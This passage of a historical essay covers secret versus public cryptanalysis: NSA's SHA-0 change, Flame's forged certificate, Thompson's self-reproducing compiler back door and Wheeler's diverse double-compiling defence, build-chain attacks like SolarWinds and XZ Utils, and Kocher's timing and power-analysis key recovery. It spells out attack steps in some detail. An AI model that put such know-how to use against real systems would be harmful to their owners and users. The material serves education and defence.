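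In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a differential attack that found collisions in SHA-0 in about 2⁶¹ steps. It did not work on SHA-1 because of the rotation NSA had added. This is good evidence that NSA had found the same weakness or a close relative at least four years earlier, though the agency never confirmed it. The rotation did not keep SHA-1 secure permanently. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published an attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, produced an actual collision in 2017. NSA may not have foreseen those attacks in 1995, or it may have foreseen them and been content to leave SHA-1 vulnerable.

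### Flame's forged certificate

In May 2012, security companies described Flame, a large espionage program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. One component posed as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. The forgers had exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still signed certificates using MD5, an older hash function for which Wang's group had published collisions in 2004.

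The forgery needed a chosen-prefix collision, which is a more demanding kind. The attacker starts from two different texts, here a harmless certificate that Microsoft would sign and a dangerous one that it wouldn't, and computes extra blocks for each until their fingerprints match. This technique was publicly known before Flame was discovered. Marc Stevens and colleagues had published a method in 2007, and a team used it in 2008 to forge a certificate authority.

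Stevens had only the dangerous certificate, not its harmless counterpart, but in June 2012 he used traces in it to show that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. He and Max Fillinger later reconstructed much of the variant and estimated that it took at least 2<sup>46.6</sup> MD5 computations. The published method needed only about 2<sup>39</sup> if it could use a longer run of extra blocks, so the secret variant was not obviously better.

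The certificate dates from February 2010, so the private variant existed at least two years before its public discovery. The variant's makers may have known about chosen-prefix collisions before 2007, or they may have read the papers and written their own version. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame.

### Cases with no known secret lead

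Three years after Biham and Shamir's paper, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for linear equations relating message, output and key bits that hold slightly more than half the time. It needs about 2⁴³ known messages to break DES, fewer than the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose them. Matsui used it to recover a DES key in 1994. Coppersmith said that resistance to this attack had not been among the design criteria, and the design of the S-boxes supports his statement. NSA may have known about the attack and kept it secret even from IBM, but no evidence of this has surfaced.

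Outsiders have also found mistakes in NSA's own work. In the early 1990s the agency designed Clipper, an encryption chip that attached a field to each message so that police with a warrant could recover the key. Blaze, whose work on safes is described above, showed in 1994 that a user could forge the field. Only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a user had to try at most 65,536 values to find a fake that other chips would accept.

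Some suspicions have turned out to be unfounded. NIST's standard elliptic curves, published in 2000, depend on constants derived from seeds that NSA supplied without explaining their origin. Cryptographers feared that NSA had picked weak curves on purpose, which was reasonable, since the agency had put a back door into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, settled the matter in October 2026 by recovering the inputs behind the seeds. They found that an NSA mathematician had generated the seeds in good faith using a date, although he remembered using a humorous sentence.

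An agency's denial that it knew of an attack is only weak evidence, because an agency that had known would probably have said the same. When researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of NSA's hacking division, told the Washington Post that NSA had neither known about the flaw nor exploited it. Four years earlier, Bloomberg had reported, citing two anonymous sources, that NSA had used Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library, for at least two years, and the agency denied that too (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Nobody has produced evidence against either denial.

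### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use." They saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said it was separate from lattice results that Anthropic had published that week (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

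Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed," but they did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

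Officials and companies withheld nearly everything else. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. His agency had learned of it through classified channels. The companies are not disclosing their methods or the exact dates. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026), nobody had said publicly as of 6 December whether the findings only weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

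Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by reading NSA's guidance closely. The agency told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. For a good 256-bit curve, the best published attack without a quantum computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves, which protect a great deal of web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He suspects an attack that runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would be no threat without a machine to run it. About seven weeks earlier, after questions about the seeds of the NIST curves had been resolved, he had recommended those curves over their main rival.

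Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that a source he considers reliable told him P-256, the most common NIST curve, was broken. Cryptographers call a cipher "broken" if it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody could attack it in practice. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, urges some caution because NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm left off its list isn't necessarily insecure. Even so, the guidance and the source together make the elliptic-curve reading more likely than not.

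If the discovery is correct, NSA may have known of it for years, though for now this is speculation. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and began demanding a higher security level from elliptic curves than from RSA. It also told suppliers who had not yet moved to curves not to bother. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts the same reversal, ten years after NSA had urged everyone to adopt curves, and gives the official reason, which was quantum computers. That reason has some basis, since a quantum computer would probably need to be somewhat smaller to break a curve than to break RSA, but it doesn't fully explain why NSA brought RSA back at the lower level. An unexplained change to SHA-0 did reflect a real secret, but the NIST seeds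 looked equally suspicious and were harmless. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against Wang's idea, though Whitehouse was relying on what NSA had told its partner.

The official advice is clearer than the reasons for it. NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, because adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that NSA suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. NIST (2026) asked organisations in general to speed up the move, starting with high-risk systems. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but Whitehouse said it was not optional. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), NCSC asks organisations to include agility in the move, meaning the ability to replace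 an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. The public mostly needs to install updates.

The two companies are now roughly where IBM was in 1974, holding a discovery and consulting the government about what to disclose. IBM said nothing for two decades. This time a warning came out within months, but it contained so little information that cryptocurrencies plunged while experts struggled to judge the danger, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes. Secrecy may also give the companies less time than it gave IBM, because two companies have already found weaknesses independently and Schneier expects openly available models to catch up in a few months.

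### How much the known gaps reveal

The table includes the earlier leads in emanations, among them the clicks of the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine.

| Attack | Secret knowledge | Public knowledge | Gap | Evidence for a secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from cipher equipment (TEMPEST) | 1943 | 1985, as a cheap demonstration | 42 years | Strong: declassified NSA history |
| Sound of a cipher machine (ENGULF) | 1956 | 1987 | 31 years | Moderate: one memoir, plausible method |
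| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years | Strong: a designer's account, and the S-boxes themselves |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 1994 or earlier | 1998 | At least 4 years | Strong for a flaw, fairly strong for this one |
| Flame's MD5 variant | February 2010 or earlier | June 2012 | At least 2 years | Strong for a separate variant, weak for a lead in the basic method |
| Linear cryptanalysis | None known | 1993 | None known | None |
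| Spectre | None known | January 2018 | None known | None: an official denial |
| Undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 | 2026 or earlier | Existence only, December 2026 | Still open | Strong that they exist; details withheld |

The gaps get shorter further down the table. The public has probably been catching up to some extent, since academic cryptography barely existed in 1974 and had become a large profession by 1998. But the table only includes attacks that have become public, so it can't yet show long gaps that began recently. An attack that an agency found in 2005 and keeps secret for forty years would not appear until 2045.

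For the same reason, the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that none exists. If *q* is the chance that somebody would have published an existing attack by now, the lack of a publication multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − *q*. If the odds were even to begin with and *q* is one half, the chance that an attack exists is still one in three. By 1989 researchers had publicly studied DES for more than a decade without publishing differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had known about all along. Estimating *q* is difficult because some of the best-equipped people looking for attacks do not publish. Soghoian notes that NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

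## From 1974: compilers that insert hidden back doors

By 1974 IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis and were keeping it secret. In June of that year, the US Air Force openly published Paul Karger and Roger Schell's description of a different attack, for which nobody demonstrated a practical defence until 2005. Karger and Schell had been testing Multics, a large multi-user operating system sold by Honeywell. The Air Force had proposed a project to strengthen Multics for use at the Pentagon, and Honeywell had declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that the Air Force commissioned their tests to prove Honeywell wrong.

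### Back doors in Multics

Karger and Schell broke in without much trouble, but an intruder who relies on a flaw loses access when somebody fixes it. So they also tried to leave a back door, which they called a trap door.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the string of numbers that the processor runs. An intruder who alters the executable directly leaves nothing in the source for a reviewer to find, but the change disappears the next time somebody recompiles that part of the system. Karger and Schell hid their first back door in a routine that Honeywell was about to revise, so they put another in a different routine. If a program called that routine with the right 72-bit password, it could read or change any word in the core of the operating system. The job took about 18 hours and $80 of computer time.

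They also wanted to know whether a manufacturer would distribute a back door to its customers. They planted a harmless change, one instruction away from a working back door, in the software for Honeywell's next machine, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. They hinted at the change in their report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

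Customers could protect themselves from altered executables by recompiling everything from source, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell explained how an intruder could defeat this precaution by altering the compiler to add a back door whenever it compiled the core of the operating system. Honeywell's PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the altered compiler could also detect when it was compiling its own source and insert the alteration into the new compiler. Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, an amount a foreign intelligence service would hardly notice.

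### Thompson's three steps

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, built such a compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of the document. In the lecture, he explained the attack in three steps.

The first is a program that prints its own source. This sounds impossible, because the program would seem to need a complete copy of itself inside itself, but an English sentence can do the same thing:

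> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line. The program likewise uses one piece of its text twice, once as instructions and once as data. It can include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

The second step shows how a compiler can retain a fact that no longer appears in its source. In the C language, programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is itself written in C, and its source contains a rule that amounts to "for \n, use the code for \n". The numeric code comes from the executable of the previous compiler, which translated the rule. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab. The old compiler would reject a rule that used \v, so the programmer writes the number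 11 instead, compiles, and installs the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can then replace the 11 with \v in the source. Every later compiler will still translate \v to 11, although the number is no longer in the source.

Thompson's third step used the same method to hide a back door:

1. He added two instructions to the compiler's source. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. The other recognised the compiler and inserted both instructions into it, using the self-copying trick.
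2. He compiled this source with the ordinary compiler and installed the result.
3. He deleted both additions from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so a reviewer could read every line of both without finding anything wrong. But anyone who compiles the login program with the compromised compiler gets the back door, and anyone who uses it to recompile the compiler gets another compiler that inserts the back door. A program's source describes what the program does only if the compiler translates it faithfully. Reviewers had assumed that it does, but they cannot confirm this by reading the compiler's source.

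Reading the executable is possible in principle but very hard work, and people normally do it with a disassembler, a program that turns the numbers back into readable instructions. Schneier (2006) notes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson's compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried his compiler on colleagues at Bell Labs, but accounts differ on how they got it. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) reports that he installed it on a machine belonging to the Unix Support Group. Doug McIlroy, who worked with him, remembers that someone in another group, the Programmer's Workbench, noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took a copy.

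That group did notice a problem with the compiler. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a mailing-list discussion, says that a mistake in his self-copying code made the compiler grow by one byte each time they recompiled it. They experimented until that code stopped working, and he is not sure they ever understood what they had found. Linderman (2021), in the same discussion, recalls that a colleague listed the compiler's subroutines and found one that was not in the source. McIlroy credits the group with finding the Trojan horse without looking for one. These are memories of events more than four decades earlier, but they agree that the executable, rather than the source, made people suspicious.

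The code became widely known in 2023. In *trusting trust code*, Cox (2023) announced that Thompson had emailed him the code and that he had published it with annotations. An archive of old Unix tapes had already put it online that summer, but nobody had noticed. The code ran on the Sixth Edition of Unix, from 1975. The published version does not have the one-byte mistake. Cox also wrote a simulator that can run the altered login program in a web browser, so anyone can watch the attack work.

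### Diverse double-compiling

Two obvious checks for such a back door don't work. The first is to recompile the compiler's source with the compiler itself and see whether the new executable is identical to the old one. Many compiler developers do this routinely to catch mistakes, but a compiler designed like Thompson's would pass because it reinserts the back door, although the one he actually built failed by a byte. The second check is to compile the source with a different compiler and compare the two executables. They will differ even if neither compiler has a back door, because different compilers produce different instructions for the same source.

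In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested, in a few sentences, a way to combine the two checks. David A. Wheeler developed the idea and demonstrated it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It needs a second compiler, *T*, from an independent source:

1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives *B*₁ = *c*(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile *s* again with *B*₁, which gives *B*₂ = *c*(*s*, *B*₁).
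3. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ and *A* contain different instructions, but if nobody has tampered with them, both are working versions of the compiler that *s* describes, so they should behave in the same way. Two compilers may translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both translations print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is an executable, so *B*₁ should turn *s* into exactly the executable that *A* would.

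If *A* contains Thompson's back door, *B*₂ will not match it, because *A* was not used to make *B*₁ or *B*₂ and so could not have inserted anything into them.

The procedure above assumes that the developers built *A* with a copy of itself. If they used an earlier version, the first step compiles that version's source instead. Wheeler added this case in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which also contains a formal proof. He tested the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, and GCC, the main free compiler for C. He also tested it on a deliberately corrupted copy of the Lisp compiler, and it exposed the corruption.

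A match proves that *A* does what its source describes only if several conditions hold. *T* must compile *s* correctly and must not contain a back door that affects this particular job. The compiler that *s* describes must always give the same output for the same input. The machines and the comparison program must also be free of tampering. A mismatch means either that *A* does not correspond to its source or that one of these conditions has failed, and the cause may not be malicious. Wheeler found that many organisations could not regenerate their own compilers because they had not recorded every setting.

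### How independent is the second compiler?

*T* can contain malicious code, as long as none of it recognises this compiler's source and corrupts the result. It can also be slow, produce slow programs or run on a different kind of processor. A small compiler with a proof of correctness would be a good choice even if nobody wanted to use it for everyday work.

An attacker could defeat the method by corrupting both compilers, and there is some evidence that independently written software is less independent than it appears. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several people write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that such shared failures are accidents, and that two compilers would not end up with the same self-copying back door by accident. That seems right, but someone could still corrupt both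 on purpose. The defender can make this harder by choosing *T* after the attack has taken place, keeping the choice secret or writing a new compiler.

In practice, testers have not always used very different compilers. In one of the few public applications outside Wheeler's own work, developers checked the compiler of GNU Mes, a small program for building larger systems from source. They ran the test on three Linux distributions and got identical results. But all three used versions of GCC and shared much of their other software. The developers later repeated the test with a different compiler.

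Diverse double-compiling does not check whether the source itself is malicious. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added calls to a data-collection routine to the programs it compiled. The method would not normally flag this. A match only lets reviewers rely on the source, which is far easier to read than the executable.

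It is also hard to apply to hardware, because comparing a chip with its design is harder than comparing two files. Chip makers also often buy parts of a design under terms that forbid them to see what is inside. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a back door that a single employee at a chip factory could add using as little as one extra logic gate.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

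The same kind of comparison can protect ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical executable. Several people can then build a program on separate machines, and if one result differs, they know something went wrong on at least one machine. Most programs are not reproducible at first, because builds often record the time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove these differences one by one.

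By 2025 some large projects had removed most of the differences between builds. The developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, reported that about 90 per cent of their packages were reproducible and set a target of 99 per cent. Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes a tool that lists which installed packages independent builders have reproduced. Commercial software is further behind. Simon Butler and colleagues interviewed software businesses in 2022 and found that they respected reproducible builds as good engineering but saw no tangible commercial benefit. When developers won't make their software reproducible, Wheeler suggests checking whether the differences are harmless, such as a changed date.

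Reproducible builds alone do not stop Thompson's attack. If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted executable.

Bootstrappable builds deal with this by relying on as few existing executables as possible. A modern C compiler needs an earlier compiler to build it, which needed an earlier one still, going back decades. Guix, another Linux distribution, replaces this history with a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand. This program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, until the chain reaches Mes and eventually GCC. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published a C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix command shell instead.

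A critic pointed out that anyone who downloads the 357-byte seed must already be using megabytes of other software. Orians (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that the seed was also available on paper. A paper copy avoids the download, but the seed still needs a processor and usually an operating system to run. The builder-hex0 project tries to remove the need for an existing operating system by building a simple one in the same way.

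Orians also argued that double-compiling achieves nothing unless the tester has either a trustworthy compiler, which bootstrapping provides, or two compilers that don't share a back door. Wheeler (2023) replied in the same discussion that his dissertation explains how to obtain either, and that double-compiling and bootstrapping help each other. Wheeler's practical argument is stronger, because a tester can use double-compiling on an existing compiler without rebuilding everything beneath it. Mes's developers used it to check one step of their own bootstrapping process.

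### Attacks on real build chains

Attackers have often corrupted the process that turns source into finished software:

| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | Did it copy itself? | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induc, 2009 | A standard library of the Delphi programming tools | Yes, through compiled programs | Antivirus companies detected it |
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | A counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools | No | Security companies examined finished apps |
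| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's build server | No | A customer investigated its own break-in |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Release files and disguised test data | No | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code | Yes, with stolen passwords and keys | Researchers noticed malicious releases |

Induc came closest to Thompson's design. When an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi installed, it replaced one of the standard libraries, and every program compiled there afterwards carried the infection. Programmers could not find it by reading their own source code. But Induc altered a library rather than the compiler, so restoring a clean copy of the library removed it. The first version did nothing except spread.

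XcodeGhost also left the programmers' source untouched. Attackers persuaded developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, that added malicious code to whatever it compiled. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected, including the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Developers could remove the malicious code by recompiling with a genuine copy of Xcode, but this would not have worked if Apple's own compiler had carried a self-copying back door. In ShadowHammer, an operation disclosed in 2019, attackers needed to change only one line in the programming tools of several games companies to make the tools use a malicious library.

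The attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose network-management software many American government agencies used. Their program waited for the company's server to start compiling, swapped one source file for a malicious version, and put the original back afterwards. About 18,000 customers installed the resulting software. FireEye discovered the back door while investigating an intrusion into its own network. Wheeler argues that independent reproducible builds are the right defence against this kind of attack, because a second machine compiling the original source would have produced a different executable.

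They would have been less useful against the attack on XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid a back door in files that looked like test data. The contributor put the script that activated it in the official release files but not in the public repository, where most people would read the source. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the release files would have reproduced the back door exactly. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

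Shai-Hulud also copied itself, but through developers' accounts instead of their compilers. It ran when a developer installed an infected package, stole any passwords and keys it could find, and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. It spread to more than 500 packages in September 2025, and anyone who opened one could find the malicious script.

None of these attacks put a self-copying back door into a compiler, and no publicly known attack of that kind has caused widespread harm. The nearest report outside Bell Labs is an anecdote by the programmer Mike Stute, which Wheeler repeats. Stute spent 15 days trying to remove unwanted messages from a program and eventually traced them to the compiler. Recompiling the compiler did not help, because a former graduate student had rigged it to reinfect itself. The compiler also added a secret password to the login program.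 Stute is the only witness to the incident, which involved one computer.

Attackers may have had easier options. A compiler's developers keep rewriting it, and the back door disappears at the next recompilation if it fails to recognise the new version. An attacker can reduce this risk by including several ways of recognising the compiler, but each addition makes discovery more likely. The SolarWinds attackers reached thousands of organisations without having to solve this problem.

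Wheeler thinks a government might still consider the trouble worthwhile, because the attack could last for years and survive every review of the source code. If a government has carried out such an attack, the public probably wouldn't know, since very few people have tested their compilers for it. Wheeler believes the check on GNU Mes was the first publicly acknowledged use of his method by someone else.

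## 1995 to today: keys recovered from timing and power use

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, an independent consultant, described an attack that needed only a record of how long the victim's software took to run, whereas Thompson had to alter the software. In *Announce*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Kocher warned that attackers could find secret keys by timing the processing of messages. Blaze, Schneier and two pioneers of public-key cryptography, Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, had already seen the results. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, paid Kocher a $1,000 prize.

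Cryptographers already knew that running time could carry information, since Lampson had described in 1973 how a program could use it to leak data on purpose. Kocher wrote in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that intuition suggested the timing of a program not designed to leak would reveal only a little, such as the number of one-bits in the key. For a 56-bit DES key, knowing that number gives an attacker just under 4 bits of information on average, leaving about 2⁵² keys to try.

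### Finding an exponent bit by bit

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, the two main public-key methods of the time, both calculate

*R* = *y*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *n*,

the remainder when *n* divides *y*<sup>*x*</sup>. An eavesdropper can see the message *y*, and *n* is public. The exponent *x* is the secret key. It is far too large for a computer to multiply *y* by itself *x* times, so the software works through the binary digits of *x* and keeps a running value. For each digit, it multiplies the running value by *y* if the digit is 1, skips that step if the digit is 0, and then squares the result.

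The total time depends on the number of ones in *x*, as people had assumed. But the time for each multiplication also varies slightly with the numbers involved, and an attacker can predict these differences. An attacker who knows the first few digits of *x* can repeat the calculation up to that point for every recorded message. They then know which multiplication comes next if the next digit is 1, and roughly how long it would take.

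Kocher first imagined a machine on which a few multiplications are extremely slow. If the next multiplication would be one of these for a certain message, yet the machine answered quickly, it must have skipped the multiplication, so the digit is 0. On real machines the differences are small, and the attacker needs statistics. The total time for one message is

*T* = *e* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*<sub>1</sub> + … + *t*<sub>*w*−1</sub>,

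where *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time for step *i*, *w* is the number of steps and *e* is measurement error. The attacker guesses the first *b* steps, calculates how long they would have taken for each message, and subtracts this from the measured total. If the guess is right, the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and the variance of what remains is Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b*)Var(*t*). If only the first *c* steps are right, it is

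Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b* + 2(*b* − *c*))Var(*t*).

Each wrong step counts twice because its real time remains in the total and the attacker has subtracted an unrelated number, which adds its own variation. (The paper misprints this expression, but its later formulas use the correct one.) The attacker therefore keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance.

With *j* measurements and little measurement error, the chance of choosing correctly between a right guess and a wrong one is about

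Φ(√(*j*(*b* − *c*) / (2(*w* − *b*)))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Kocher tested this on a 120-megahertz Pentium running RSAREF, a common cryptographic toolkit. A multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average and typically varied by 12. RSAREF handles two digits at a time, so a 256-bit exponent takes 128 steps, of which he ignored the first. For the hardest step, with 250 measurements, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *w* = 127, the formula gives Φ(√(250/252)), or 0.84.

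He observed a success rate of 0.885, from 2,168 successes in 2,450 trials. But his 20 groups of measurements at 127 positions would give 2,540 trials, so the printed total may be an error. If so, the rate was 0.854, even closer to the prediction.

An attacker who was right 84 per cent of the time at each of 127 steps would almost certainly get the whole key wrong. With 1,000 measurements, the figure for the hardest step rises to 98 per cent, and later steps are easier because less unexplained variation remains. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after a wrong guess the attacker's running values no longer match the victim's and further subtractions stop reducing the variance. With 250 measurements, the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of rejecting a wrong guess made five steps earlier, and the attacker can then go back and try another. Against RSAREF, the calculation takes only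 about four times as much work as the victim did, not counting work wasted on wrong guesses.

### Random delays and blinding

Adding a random delay to every reply makes a timing attack harder but does not prevent it. The delay has nothing to do with the key, so it averages out over many measurements, like the noise in van Eck's television pictures. The number of measurements needed rises with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a system's response times vary by 10 milliseconds and an attacker can break it with 1,000 measurements. A random delay that varies by one second is 100 times noisier, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as many measurements, or ten million. To vary that much, the delay would have to average several seconds. Most attackers could not collect ten million timings, but cryptographers expect a much larger margin, since ten million is only about 2²³ and even DES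 has 2⁵⁶ keys.

Kocher recommended blinding, which he adapted from a method for signing messages without seeing them. The computer picks a secret random number *r* and multiplies the message by *r*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *e* is now the public RSA exponent. It then applies the secret exponent to the product. The two exponents cancel for *r*, so

(*r*<sup>*e*</sup>*y*)<sup>*x*</sup> mod *n* = *r* · *y*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *n*,

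and dividing by *r* gives the ordinary answer. With toy numbers, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *x* = 7 and *y* = 4. Without blinding, 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16. If *r* = 2, the computer works on 2³ × 4 = 32 instead. The remainder of 32⁷ is 32, and dividing by 2 gives 16 again.

The attacker knows the 4 but not the 32, so they cannot simulate the calculation or predict which multiplications will be slow. Blinding requires little extra computation. The average time still reveals roughly how many ones the exponent contains, which is about as much as people had originally thought timing revealed. Kocher admitted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, since someone could design a contrived multiplication routine that leaks information despite it.

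### Power analysis

In June 1998 Kocher announced that a device's power use also reveals its keys, as NSA had noticed with rotor machines decades earlier. He wrote in *Differential Power Analysis* that his company, Cryptography Research, had tried the attack on a large number of smart cards and "found all to be vulnerable". He did not believe that any card on the market was immune. The full paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, also titled *Differential Power Analysis*, followed in 1999. By then they had extracted keys from almost 50 products, not all of them cards.

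A smart card is a small computer that draws its power from the reader, so anyone who controls the reader can put a resistor in the supply line and record the current. The recording equipment cost less than $400. In simple power analysis, the attacker just looks at the recording, called a trace. The trace clearly shows the 16 rounds of DES and, at higher magnification, individual instructions. If the card multiplies only when a key digit is 1, the attacker can read the digits from the trace. Designers can prevent this fairly easily by making the card follow the same sequence of instructions for every key.

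Differential power analysis is much harder to prevent because it finds effects too small to see in any one trace. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, demonstrate it on a smart card running AES, the cipher that replaced DES as the American standard. They recorded 4,000 traces of the card encrypting random messages under one key. Early in each encryption, the card combines a byte *X* of the message with a byte *K* of the key and looks up the result in a public table *S*, giving *I* = *S*[*X* ⊕ *K*]. The attacker knows *X*, and *K* has only 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker does the following:

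1. Predict the lowest bit of *I* for every trace.
2. Sort the traces into two piles, one where the predicted bit is 1 and one where it is 0.
3. Average each pile at every instant and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is wrong, the predicted bits are almost unrelated to what the card did, so the piles are practically random and the difference between their averages stays close to zero. If the guess is right, the difference peaks whenever the card was handling that bit. For this card, the average reading at the moment of the lookup was 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units, so a single trace is of little use. But with 2,000 traces in each pile, the random error in the difference is only about 0.3 units, which makes a gap of 5 unmistakable.

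The correct value, 103, produced large peaks. The attacker can reuse the same traces for the other 15 bytes of the key, so 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses replace a search through 2¹²⁸ keys. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which moments in the traces are revealing, and needs to know little or nothing about how the maker built the card.

Kocher's company already had patents pending on defences when it announced the attack. Shielding and added noise increase the number of traces an attacker needs. That may be enough if the attacker has limited access to the device, but Kocher did not recommend relying on these measures where attackers could take the device away. Masking goes further by splitting every sensitive value into two or more random-looking parts that the card handles separately, so that no single part is correlated with the key. An attacker can respond by combining measurements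 from several moments, as Kocher anticipated in 1998. He and his colleagues also proposed designing cryptography to tolerate a stated amount of leakage, an idea that later developed into leakage-resilient cryptography.

Smart-card makers adopted these defences, and certification laboratories now test for power analysis, but testing isn't conclusive. Kocher and colleagues reported that several vulnerable products had passed reviews that analysed the data naively, and the chip in the YubiKey that Roche studied had also passed its evaluations. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) still recommends masking for embedded devices that use the newest algorithms.

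### Why the mathematics survived

None of these attacks made it easier to factor large numbers or to find an AES key from messages and their encryptions. Nobody had proved that either task was hard. Cryptographers trusted RSA because nobody had published a fast way to factor the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer. Some ways of using RSA are provably secure if the basic RSA operation is hard to undo, as cryptographers believe it is. AES has no such proof. Its designers showed that it resists differential and linear cryptanalysis, and years of public attempts have produced no practical attack on the full cipher.

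The arguments that these systems are secure assume an attacker who sees only the specified inputs and outputs. An RSA exponentiation is very hard to undo as a whole, but it consists of hundreds of small steps, and telling whether a step performs a multiplication or skips it is easy. Timing and power measurements let an attacker work on the steps separately.

This is why engineers could repair the implementations and keep the algorithms. A signature made with blinding is identical to one made without it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are in the mathematics, so more careful programming would not remove them.

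### A key stolen over a network

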